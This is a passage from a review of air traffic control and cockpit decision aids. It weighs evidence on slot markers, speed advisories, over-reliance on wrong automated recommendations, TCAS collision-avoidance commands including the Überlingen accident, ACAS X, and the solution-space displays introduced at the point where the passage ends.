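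Callantine and colleagues looked more closely at two of the Phoenix simulations. The controllers knew the airport well but had never used the tools. They worked the traffic first with their usual methods and then, about two months later, with the new schedule and displays. Terminal controllers again said they used the slot marker most and the timeline second most, and they treated the speed advisories only as a reference.

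The controllers' workload ratings rose with the tools, although the averages stayed at or below "moderate". Looking across all the simulations, Robinson and colleagues say that controllers often reported less work with the tools. The most likely reason for the difference is inexperience. The controllers had decades of practice in one method and were learning another, and four days of training may not have been enough. Terminal controllers found the traffic more manageable with the tools, but en-route controllers, who handle aircraft before they reach the terminal area, found it less manageable because they now had to deliver each aircraft on time.

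In June 2015, retired controllers helped NASA redesign the display. Callantine, Bienert and colleagues describe in *Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Interoperability Between Terminal Sequencing and Spacing* how two teams of four tried seven arrangements of the spacing tools and a separate set of proximity alerts. The controllers reported using the slot markers for nearly every aircraft and consulting the speed advisories for about half. The advisories fared better than in Los Angeles, though the questions differed.

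The controllers then agreed on an eighth arrangement. It kept the slot markers for everyone but took speed advisories and early/late codes away from the final controllers. Feeder controllers would see the advisories and codes only if an aircraft was at least 30 seconds off schedule, compared with five seconds in the earlier Los Angeles simulation.

This suggests a more limited role for the advisory than its designers intended. For an error of 10 seconds, an experienced controller can see from the circle roughly what to do. With 40 seconds to lose, the circle is further away and it is harder to judge whether changing speed alone will be enough, so a calculated advisory is worth the space on the screen. Final controllers have less distance left to make corrections and pay more attention to the gaps between aircraft. The new arrangement received the best average ratings for workload and managing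 spacing, but the controllers had designed it themselves and tried it last, after several days of practice.

### From simulation to the FAA

The FAA adopted the scheduler and displays together as Terminal Sequencing and Spacing. Warwick reported in *FAA To Deploy Terminal-Airspace Sequencing Tool From 2018* a plan to install the system at nine major US airports by 2022. The schedule slipped, and slides from NASA (2019) showed national deployment starting in Denver in 2020.

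A trial in May 2015 had already shown that controllers delivered fewer aircraft on time when the overall schedule was disrupted. Working controllers with no previous experience of the system used a prototype at an FAA laboratory. Sharma and Wynnyk report in *Assessment of Delivery Accuracy in an Operational-Like Environment* that, without disruptions, en-route controllers got 85% to 90% of aircraft, depending on the route, to the terminal area within the required 30 seconds of their scheduled time. With disruptions, they did so for 53% to 83% of aircraft.

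In one busy run, a change in how the airport used its runways forced the scheduler to delay the whole stream. One controller's eleven aircraft then had to absorb more than 140 minutes of delay in total, up from two or three. Speed changes can't absorb that much, so the controllers had to turn aircraft off their routes. Slot markers would also be much less helpful in such a case. Kupfer and colleagues had kept schedule errors small enough for each marker to stay near its aircraft, and warned that distant markers could be confusing where routes merge.

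Controllers have traditionally spaced aircraft by distance. In *FAA Deployment of Controller Tools for PBN* (2015), the transport department's inspector general raised the move to spacing by time as another concern, describing it as a significant cultural change.

The FAA's slides for its *4th TBO Industry Day* (2022), held on 7 September, list the programme as on hold in two regions, the Northwest Mountain, which includes Denver, and the Southwest. The slides don't give a specific reason, but the FAA had told its industry advisers in March about a significant budget shortfall and asked them which of six modernisation programmes mattered most, according to NAC's *Prioritize NextGen Programs for Implementation* (2022). One of the six was Time Based Flow Management, the scheduling system that Terminal Sequencing and Spacing extends. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later reported that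 the FAA had extended its deadlines for spacing and sequencing systems and blamed the pandemic for much of the delay across its programmes.

There is no sign that the programme has resumed. The FAA's *NextGen Final Report* (2025), which covers two decades of airspace modernisation, does not list Terminal Sequencing and Spacing among either the completed improvements or those that will continue. The report would probably have mentioned a working system at a major airport, though the omission doesn't prove that the FAA cancelled it. Controllers praised the slot marker in simulations, but they still do not seem to use it at work.

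The programme's stall is weak evidence about the merits of the display, because much of the wider modernisation effort also fell short. Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push* reports the inspector general's finding that only 16% of the promised benefits had materialised by late 2024.

### Speed advisories in en-route control

Speed advisories did reach working controllers, but in a different part of the flight. According to the FAA's final report, Ground-based Interval Management-Spacing was introduced in 2014. This software suggests speeds to en-route controllers so that aircraft reach a point further along their route on time. The 2022 slides still list it as a current capability for traffic from Phoenix to Denver.

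The 2015 laboratory trial included these advisories on some arrival routes, while controllers on other routes used conventional methods to meet the schedule. Sharma and Wynnyk compared how many aircraft reached the terminal area within 30 seconds of their scheduled time:

| | With speed advisories | Conventional methods |
|---|---|---|
| No disruption to the overall schedule | 89% of 133 aircraft | 88% of 473 |
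| Schedule disrupted | 77% of 57 aircraft | 70% of 212 |

The results were almost identical in normal conditions. The seven-point advantage under disruption would matter if it were real, because controllers are busiest then. But the smaller group had only 57 aircraft, so the advantage could easily be due to chance. The routes also differed in traffic and airspace, so the advisories may not explain the gap.

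Sharma and Wynnyk also found that 98% of aircraft with an advisory met a looser target of one minute at points further out, compared with 89% of aircraft for which the software could find no suitable speed. But the aircraft without advisories generally had more time to lose, so they were harder to deliver on time anyway. The 98% figure also covers every aircraft that had an advisory on the screen, whether or not the controller passed it on.

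All of these figures come from a simulation. Neither Sharma and Wynnyk nor the FAA's final report gives data on how often en-route controllers issue the advised speeds in daily work, how often they change them, or whether punctuality improved after 2014. Such field data would be especially useful because these controllers have no slot markers to use instead.

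## What happens when the planner's advice is wrong?

People often follow wrong advice, and they tend to do worse than they would have done with no aid at all. Performance usually suffers more when the aid recommends an action than when it only describes the situation, although the experiments that compare the two are small. NASA's arrival simulations are little help here, because controllers had a slot marker beside each speed advisory and could ignore an advisory they doubted with almost no penalty. Other researchers have tested wrong advice by giving people an aid that is usually useful and then making it fail.

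### Describing the problem or naming the response

In an early comparison, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft with the help of an aid. The aid gave some people status information about the aircraft and others a recommendation about how to respond to it. Both kinds of help were useful when accurate. When they were inaccurate, performance suffered least among the people who had only the status information.

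Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made the comparison with pilots flying in icing conditions. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but the correct responses are nearly opposite, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other makes the problem worse. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the type of icing, and nine had a command display that also showed how to respond.

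Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. With inaccurate information, they did worse than pilots with no aid, and the drop was larger with the command display. Manzey and colleagues attribute this result mainly to pilots who followed the aid even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern when 18 people performed a military targeting task with aids at two levels of reliability. One aid supplied information, and three others gave increasing support for the decision itself. Every aid improved performance when it was right. When the aids were wrong, people made less accurate decisions than they did without an aid, and accuracy fell most with the aid that recommended a single best decision.

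All three experiments favour displays that describe the situation over displays that tell the operator what to do, but the evidence is limited. In the icing study, the comparison between the two displays included only 18 pilots. A wrong diagnosis on the status display also left pilots worse off than no diagnosis. None of the experiments tested a target display, which also depends on the planner's choice of goal, so the results apply to target displays only in part.

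Manzey and colleagues expected the same difference in their experiment with a simulated life-support system but did not find it. Their 56 engineering students worked either unaided or with one of three aids, which ranged from diagnosis alone to automatic repair. The students' tendency to accept a wrong diagnosis without proper checks did not depend on which aid they had. One possible reason is that the operator in this task chooses a repair to match the fault, so the diagnosis practically determines the repair. By contrast, a controller who knows that an aircraft is 20 seconds early still has several sensible speeds to choose from. A status display may therefore protect people only in situations that leave them a decision to make.

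There is even some evidence in the opposite direction. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others, on the same kind of task, in which one aid carried out its repairs automatically unless the operator vetoed them. People who worked with it spent more time checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions. But the veto had a fixed time limit, so the two groups were under different time pressure, which may explain the result.

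The share of people who follow wrong advice varies widely. In two earlier studies from Manzey's group, 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% did in the other. Most of those who accepted it had not looked at the readings that would have exposed the error. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. Besides failing to look, and looking but deferring to the aid, a later experiment identified a third kind of lapse, in which people called up the contradictory readings but seem not to have taken them in.

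### How reliable does an advisory need to be?

A break-even rule follows from these results. Suppose that a directive advisory, compared with a status display, produces a benefit G when it is right and a loss L when it is wrong. If it is right with probability p, the average gain is p × G − (1 − p) × L, which is positive only if p is greater than L ÷ (G + L).

For example, a correct speed advisory might save a controller 10 seconds of working out a speed (G), and a wrong one might add 40 seconds of work to put the aircraft back on schedule (L). L is then four times G, so the advisory has to be right more than 80% of the time to be worth showing.

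| Loss when wrong, compared with benefit when right | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 80% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 19 times as large | 95% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

G and L are both measured relative to the status display, which can be wrong too. If an icing sensor fails, the status display also misleads the pilot, and L counts only the additional harm from the command, which makes it smaller than it first appears. But G is often small as well when there is plenty of time to think, because a person with good information would have found the right action anyway.

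The rule assumes that people follow every advisory, but in practice they catch some of the errors. If they catch a share c of them, and doing so causes no loss of its own, the loss shrinks to (1 − c) × L. In the two life-support studies, between 25% and 79% of participants avoided the error. With L still four times G, a share of 25% would lower the required reliability from 80% to 75%, and a share of 79% would lower it to 46%. These figures are only illustrative, because the studies used a different task, but they show that the supervisor's behaviour can matter as much as the quality of the software.

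Checking takes time, however. Suppose our controller spends 5 seconds checking each advisory and catches half of the wrong ones. Checking then saves time overall only if the advisory is right less than 75% of the time. But even at 75%, the advisory is not worth having. With these numbers, the controller should either follow the advisory without checking it or turn it off. Checking makes more sense when errors are more serious or easier to spot.

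An overall reliability figure can also mislead if easy cases dominate it. Suppose there are 100 early aircraft, and 90 are so easy that the controller would choose the advised speed anyway. The advisory is right for all 90 and for 5 of the 10 hard ones, so it is 95% reliable overall. But it changes what the controller does only in the hard cases, where it saves 50 seconds in total and loses 200. The advisory fails the test because the reliability that matters is its 50% in those cases.

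Errors can also share a cause. If the wind forecast is wrong, the advisories for a whole stream of aircraft may be wrong, and a controller who could easily repair one mistake has to repair a dozen at once. The rule doesn't account for this because it averages over cases. It also treats a rare disaster as equivalent to many small delays, and it leaves out any skill that people lose by not choosing actions themselves. It is mainly useful for making designers estimate G and L before they argue about whether 90% is good enough. G is much larger for collision-avoidance commands, where a few seconds of hesitation can be fatal, than for a landing schedule.

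### A poor route through a storm

The icing and targeting aids advised on one decision at a time. A planner more often proposes a whole plan, which takes longer to check and can be wrong in less obvious ways. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied this with 30 airline pilots who had to reroute a flight around bad weather.

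Ten pilots had only a sketching tool. They clicked points on a map to draw a route, and the computer filled in the fuel, times and best altitudes. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also proposed a route automatically at the start of each case. All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order.

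The third case was designed so that the computer would recommend a poor route. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, and for a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. One of the ten pilots who only sketched routes chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask the computer for a route and four of the ten who received one automatically.

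Layton and colleagues predicted this order but report no significance test for these choices, and the numbers are too small to establish the order. With ten pilots in each group, a gap at least as large as one against four would appear by chance about 15% of the time.

How the pilots reached their choices is more informative. Nine of the ten who received the automatic proposal worked out detailed routes on both sides of the storm, compared with five of the pilots who only sketched. Several of those who received the proposal drew or requested a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast at some altitudes late in the flight, and rejected the route for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's eastern route without examining it as critically. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

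Layton and colleagues object to explaining such choices simply as over-reliance, if that means blind acceptance, because these pilots looked at alternatives and put considerable work into the decision. The proposal seems to have acted as a default that pilots would replace only with an alternative free of obvious faults. When an alternative failed that test, they could fall back on the proposal without holding it to the same standard.

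The first case shows how a display can change what people think about even when the advice is sound. All 30 pilots went north of a storm. In each group given computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's path, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes took that path, and six stayed further north. To sketch a route, they had to zoom in and choose each leg, and at one point they had to choose between turning towards the storm and keeping clear of it. This made them consider whether the forecast might be wrong. The other pilots mostly looked at the finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

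Layton and colleagues had predicted in general terms that sketching would make pilots think harder about uncertainty, but they did not foresee that it would matter in this case. They admit that they made the same oversight as the pilots who were given the automatic proposal. Their experience shows the risk of predicting a display's effects without testing it.

Pilots who sketched their own routes also sometimes planned badly. In the second case, tailwinds made the northern route clearly better, and 19 of the 20 pilots with access to computer routes took it. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the wind display. In the Texas case, one pilot drew a route around the entire storm that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western one. The one sketcher who chose the dangerous eastern route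 did so without any suggestion from the computer, after picking each leg separately and never comparing the two sides as a whole. The computer's proposals were reasonable in three of the four cases.

The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Drawing on both groups, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) conclude in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* that a recommendation shown early in a person's evaluation can influence how they assess the situation as well as which option they choose. Designers often rely on a person to catch a planner's mistakes, but this safeguard is weaker when the person sees the planner's recommendation first, because their judgement is no longer independent of it.

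### Diverting to a crowded airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, ran a similar test thirty years later with 32 professional pilots from German airlines. Each pilot flew a simulator alone and had to choose where to land after something went wrong. A tablet beside them listed nearby airports with their runways, weather, distance and fuel on arrival.

The four groups of eight saw different versions:

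- **Recommendations:** in an emergency, the software ranked the airports and marked up to three as its choices.
- **Continuous hints:** the list was available throughout the flight, with possible problems in yellow or red, but no ranking.
- **Both:** pilots had the hints during normal flight and the recommendations in an emergency.
- **Neither:** in an emergency, pilots had the plain list.

In the critical scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative nearby. But it took no account of traffic, and the other pilots bound for Hamburg would also be considering Hanover. When the same thing happened in reality, Hanover filled up. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as over-relying on the software if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

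| | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Neither | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The gap between recommendations and the plain list is large but uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 from a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase in over-reliance. A two-sided test on the same counts gives 0.04. A standard correction for the three such comparisons they made would raise even the one-sided value slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. They estimate that recommendations made the error six times as likely, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39, which just includes 1, the value for no effect.

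The effect looks smaller in the second column of the table. Two of the pilots with the plain list also overlooked the traffic, but they avoided Hanover because they preferred Berlin for other reasons, such as its being closer. They don't count as having over-relied because no recommendation drew them to Hanover. Five pilots with the plain list thought of the traffic, compared with two with recommendations, and that difference could easily be chance. The recommendations may have done some of their harm by steering pilots who would have overlooked the traffic anyway.

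The relevant comparison for a designer choosing between an advisory and a less directive display is six pilots with recommendations against four with hints. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so the study gives little support to the idea that hints are safer than recommendations, or that a combination is safer than either.

Hints also biased the pilots. The software showed slightly wet runways in red, and Berlin had one. Seven of the eight pilots with the plain list chose Berlin, and pilots in that group mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. Pilots who saw the red marking often said the runway was fine but still found the colour hard to ignore. Only four of the eight with hints chose Berlin, and none of those with recommendations did. A display can push people towards an option without recommending it, by making the others look worse.

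Recommendations saved less time than one might expect. After an engine failure in an earlier scenario, where the advice was good, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than those with the plain list, pilots with hints 99 seconds sooner, and pilots with both 119 seconds sooner. The differences among the three aided groups were not significant. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both aids decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was not significant either. In the Hamburg scenario, where nobody was in a hurry, the groups took about the same time.

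Zhang and colleagues suggest that pilots given only recommendations were slower because they had to check them, while pilots who had been following the list could treat the recommendation as confirmation of a plan they already had. That is plausible, but timing started only when the pilot called up the list or switched it to emergency mode. Pilots with continuous hints had been able to study the airports before then, so some of the time they saved came from doing that work earlier. This is still a real advantage, because time matters more once an emergency has begun.

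The heart-attack scenario also shows that people can agree with advice without being influenced by it. The software recommended Casablanca, and the researchers expected pilots to resist because the pilots they had consulted beforehand wanted to stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including all but one of those who saw no recommendation. If the researchers had tested only pilots who saw the recommendation, they might have mistaken this agreement for obedience.

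Timing may matter here as it did in the flight-planning studies. In the Hamburg scenario, three of the pilots with recommendations ignored them at first and looked for their own options. Only two pilots with recommendations thought of the traffic, and both were among these three. Some designs force this order by hiding the recommendation until the person has made an initial choice. Zhang and colleagues note that this can reduce over-reliance but that people dislike it, partly because they get no help with the first choice. Explaining the advice is a more popular remedy, but the results so far are mixed.

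### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers see these results as an example of the lumberjack effect, a more general pattern in which more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse. The name comes from the observation that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation.

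A meta-analysis of 18 studies, published in 2014, tested how performance changes with more automation. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always improved with more automation and −1 if it always got worse. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for doing the task by hand after the automation failed. Workload tended to fall with more automation, and so did situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what it will do next. The ranks were based on which differences were statistically significant in each study, so the averages reflect the consistency of the effects, not their size.

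A status display becomes a directive advisory roughly where the aid goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In six studies that compared aids on either side of this boundary, the average correlation for manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This figure has had a lot of influence on advice to designers, but only two of the studies seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin.

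A breakdown also differs from wrong advice because the supervisor knows that the aid has stopped working and has to remember how to do the job, whereas with wrong advice the supervisor has to notice the error. The meta-analysis grouped errors such as following wrong advice with direct tests of what people knew, under situation awareness, and the average correlation for that category was a modest −0.29. People often cite the meta-analysis for the dangers of wrong recommendations, but it offers weaker support than the icing and targeting experiments.

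Most of the 18 studies used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning's criticism centers on the lack of evidence from complex workplaces. In their earlier critique, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks cannot be scaled up to predict how people will perform in a control room.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews follow realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, although it was predicted to fall. They found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with a failure.

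Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the computer support kept working. A test of the theory needs the support itself to fail or mislead.
- The measure of situation awareness asked which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The crews' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern, and the researchers gave them too little weight.
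- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so there was nothing to compare with performance during the failure.

The first objection is the most damaging. The aid is designed to help crews handle problems such as a broken valve, and it would be odd if better support from a working aid made them worse at it. The objection about sample size is also fair, but it applies equally to much of the research on the other side, including the icing study. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning accuse their critics of a misrepresentation and stand by their conclusion that the theory lacks support in complex work. Wickens and colleagues had already conceded part of this by accepting that the question remains open for real workplaces.

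In 2024 the two critics reconsidered what should count as an automation failure in an experiment. They used several airline accidents to show that real failures are much more intricate than the ones researchers usually stage. It is easy to build a laboratory aid that simply stops, or that gives one wrong answer while every other instrument is correct. The Hanover recommendation is closer to the intricate kind of failure, because every number on the pilots' screens was correct and the software had worked as its designers intended.

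## When is a direct command the better interface?

Airborne collision avoidance is the strongest case for directive advisories. When two airliners are on a collision course, their pilots may have less than a minute to react. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in each cockpit issues a command to climb, descend or level off. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control as a last resort when controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart.

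### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

The FAA's booklet on TCAS version 7.1 explains the method. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and tracks their distance and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left until the closest approach. When 20 to 48 seconds remain, depending on altitude, a voice says "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns yellow on a traffic display. The crew should look for it and get ready, but not manoeuvre on this warning alone. When 15 to 35 seconds remain, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to fly or avoid certain vertical speeds.

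To choose a direction, the software projects the other aircraft's path and compares a climb with a descent. It assumes that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g to 1,500 feet per minute. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without crossing. It then chooses the mildest sufficient command, which for a descending aircraft may be to level off.

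How far an aircraft in level flight would climb before the closest approach depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. The table gives approximate distances.

| Own altitude | Warning time | Separation sought | Climb if the pilot reacts in 5 seconds | Climb if the pilot reacts in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 to 42,000 feet | 35 seconds | 600 feet | 710 feet | 590 feet |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 25 seconds | 350 feet | 460 feet | 340 feet |
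| 1,000 to 2,350 feet | 15 seconds | 300 feet | 210 feet | 90 feet |

If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units coordinate. The first to choose a climb sends a message that restricts the other to downward advisories. If both choose the same direction at once, the unit with the higher identification number reverses its choice.

TCAS keeps checking whether the manoeuvre will work. If the other aircraft changes course, TCAS can strengthen "climb" to "increase climb", at 2,500 feet per minute, or reverse it to "descend, descend NOW". For these later commands, TCAS assumes a reaction time of only 2.5 seconds.

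### Why a traffic display is not enough

A pilot with only the traffic display would have to estimate where both aircraft will be in half a minute, choose a direction and decide how hard to manoeuvre. Even a good decision to climb could fail, because the other pilot might reason the same way and climb too. A target display showing a safe altitude would make the direction clear, but the pilot would still have to work out how fast to get there.

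The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS combines a command with a target and a constraint. As a voice says "climb, climb", the vertical speed indicator typically shows a green band of speeds to reach and a red band to avoid. The pilot can start climbing on hearing the command and use the bands to judge how fast to climb.

A command's wording has to be clear on its own. Earlier versions of the TCAS II collision-avoidance system sometimes said "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to reduce it. Some pilots increased it instead and flew closer to the other aircraft. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off", even though levelling off is sometimes a bigger change than the situation requires.

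Pilots sometimes have information that TCAS lacks. They may have the other aircraft in sight, or know that it is about to level off 1,000 feet away. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that most resolution advisories recorded in the United States came during normal, safe operations, and that about half involved aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart in visual conditions.

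Obeying an advisory can still make sense even if it is probably unnecessary. Following an unnecessary advisory should typically take an aircraft no more than 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude, while ignoring a necessary one could kill everyone on board. By the break-even rule, if the benefit of following a necessary advisory is 1,000 times the harm of following an unnecessary one, obeying is worthwhile even if only about one advisory in 1,000 is necessary. A more serious objection would be that commands could cause collisions. According to the FAA's booklet, TCAS will induce some near-collisions, but its safety study estimated that the total with TCAS would be less than a tenth of the number without it.

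### How often pilots comply

Pilots often respond to TCAS advisories late or too weakly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, analysed a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace for EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation. They classified the responses to about 1,000 initial advisories in two ways. The strict method used only the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds, while the other allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the limits on acceleration.

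| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Allowing for reaction and acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% (includes no response) | 31% |
| No response | – | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Most of the aircraft that the strict method counted as "opposite" probably did not manoeuvre in the wrong direction, although the aviation site OPSGROUP took the strict figures to mean that 34% of aircraft had. Aircraft that received a TCAS advisory to stop climbing were often climbing at more than 2,000 feet per minute. If a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute reacts exactly as TCAS assumes, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute after 8 seconds, and the strict method can count that as an opposite response. The share of these advisories counted as "opposite" fell from 42% at 8 seconds to 14% at 16 seconds, among those that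 lasted that long.

Even by the more generous method, only about a third of the advisories to climb or descend produced the required response. Among 38 aircraft in level flight, 2 had responded adequately after 8 seconds and 24 had not responded at all. Later advisories that strengthen or reverse the first leave the least time to respond, and by the strict method, pilots responded too weakly or in the wrong direction to 18 of 29 of them.

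Radar data can't show why pilots don't follow advisories. They may ignore an advisory because they can see the other aircraft, but compliance was also poor at high altitudes, where it is harder to see the other aircraft in time. Gaps in training are another possible reason. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that training covers some of the rarer advisories, such as those that cross the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

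Following a climb or descend advisory seems to increase vertical separation. In close encounters with a single such advisory, the 7 aircraft whose pilots followed it passed the other aircraft with an average of about 460 feet of vertical separation, compared with 280 feet for the 26 whose pilots did not respond. These groups are small, and the encounters may have differed in other ways.

### Two commands over Überlingen

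On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. With 43 seconds left, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS told them to climb and told the 757's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the 757's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board (German accident investigators BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

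The investigators concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the 757 had stayed level. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

The rules did not make clear which command had priority. DW's *Contradictions in flight rules put passengers at risk* reported soon afterwards that European officials thought pilots had to follow the onboard system, while Russian officials expected pilots to consider both instructions and decide for themselves. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, so a crew could reasonably conclude that the controller had priority.

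TCAS could have reversed its commands, but the software on the Tupolev calculated separation as if the crew were climbing as instructed. It therefore kept predicting enough separation until just before the collision, even though the aircraft was descending. TCAS version 7.1 can detect this kind of vertical chase and issue a reversal.

According to MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its rules in November 2003 to give resolution advisories precedence over controllers' instructions. Pilots must follow an advisory unless doing so would be more dangerous, for example because of terrain or a stall. US guidance also lets a crew decline if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Once a pilot reports following an advisory, US controllers must not give a conflicting instruction. But a controller may not know about the advisory until the pilot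 reports it, so the German investigators also recommended sending it to the controller's screen automatically, FlightGlobal reported.

### ACAS X and its table of costs

TCAS relies on a large set of hand-written rules and a fixed model of how pilots respond. Its planned successor, ACAS X, gets its advisories from a table that engineers compute in advance. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe how they divide possible encounters into as many as 10 million states, defined by the aircraft's positions and velocities. For each state, they calculate the expected cost of every advisory, and of staying silent:

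expected cost = cost of the advisory now + the sum, over possible next states, of (probability of that state × lowest expected cost from there)

A near-collision carries a very large penalty, an alert carries a small one, and reversing or strengthening an advisory adds a further penalty. The calculation uses dynamic programming, starting at the moment of a possible collision and working backwards one step at a time.

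Suppose a system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near-collision and 50 to an alert. If the chance of a near-collision is 2% without an alert and 0.1% with a command to climb, the expected penalty is 200 for silence and 60 for the command, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the chance without an alert is only 0.4%, the expected penalty for silence is 40, which is less than the penalty for an alert, so the system gives no alert.

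In flight, the system estimates the aircraft's state every second and looks up the best action, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. Sometimes the best action is to wait. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it may become clear after a short delay which will end up higher, so the system can avoid giving a command it would have to reverse. The model also includes a wide range of pilot reaction times, so the advice depends less on every pilot responding within 5 seconds.

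In simulations, ACAS X cut near-collisions from 9.0% to 4.8% of the number expected with no system, and gave 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. However, it gave 38% more alerts on approaches to parallel runways, which the designers had not modeled. ACAS X now has versions for airliners, drones and helicopters, according to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*.

### Do people respond faster to commands?

The laboratory evidence that people react faster to a command such as "climb" than to a description of the problem is weaker than one might expect. In Andre and Wickens's flight-control experiment, status displays were better when people had to describe an indicator's state aloud, but neither format had an advantage when people had to correct that state by hand. The results also suggested that keeping several displays consistent may matter more than finding the most natural format for each one.

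The main advantage of TCAS is that two pilots on a collision course don't have to predict each other's movements and choose compatible manoeuvres themselves. A command saves them that work even if they read it no faster than a status display. The experiment doesn't test this advantage, because someone correcting a simple indicator has little to decide once they understand it.

### When a command is worth giving

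Commands are most useful when the person doesn't have time to work out a good action. A controller with an aircraft 20 seconds off schedule may have several minutes to correct it, while a pilot with a 25-second collision warning has to start maneuvering almost immediately.

Direct commands also help when people must take compatible actions and have no time to talk. This works only if everyone knows which source of commands to obey. Adding a second adviser can make things worse, even if both give good advice.

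Direct commands must rarely cause harm, though it is acceptable if they are often unnecessary. The icing experiment, in which wrong commands caused harm, shows that this requirement holds even when time is short.

Finally, a command is safer when the person is unlikely to know something important that the software has missed. The pilots diverting from Hamburg, by contrast, could work out for themselves that Hanover might fill up.

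## What do displays of permitted actions add?

Controllers usually have more time than a pilot facing a collision, so there is less reason to give them a single command. A constraint display shows which actions would keep the aircraft apart and leaves the choice to the controller. In one small experiment, such a display cut both the number of instructions controllers gave and the workload they reported. But these displays don't show which of the safe actions is best, and novices who use them tend to pick actions that are only just safe.

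The idea comes from ecological interface design, an approach that Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out around 1990. *Solution Space Concept* (Klomp, Riegman and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim of this approach as making the constraints of the work visible enough that people can see what is possible and use their own skills to act on it. In air traffic control, some of these constraints are physical, such as an aircraft's top speed, and others are rules, such as the minimum distance between aircraft.

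### Drawing the diagram

The solution-space diagram plots the headings and speeds open to one aircraft and marks the ones that lead to a conflict. Suppose a controller is handling an aircraft flying north at 450 knots. Another aircraft at the same altitude is 30 nautical miles north and 30 nautical miles east of it, flying west at the same speed. Both will reach the same point in four minutes, and the rules require at least 5 nautical miles between them.

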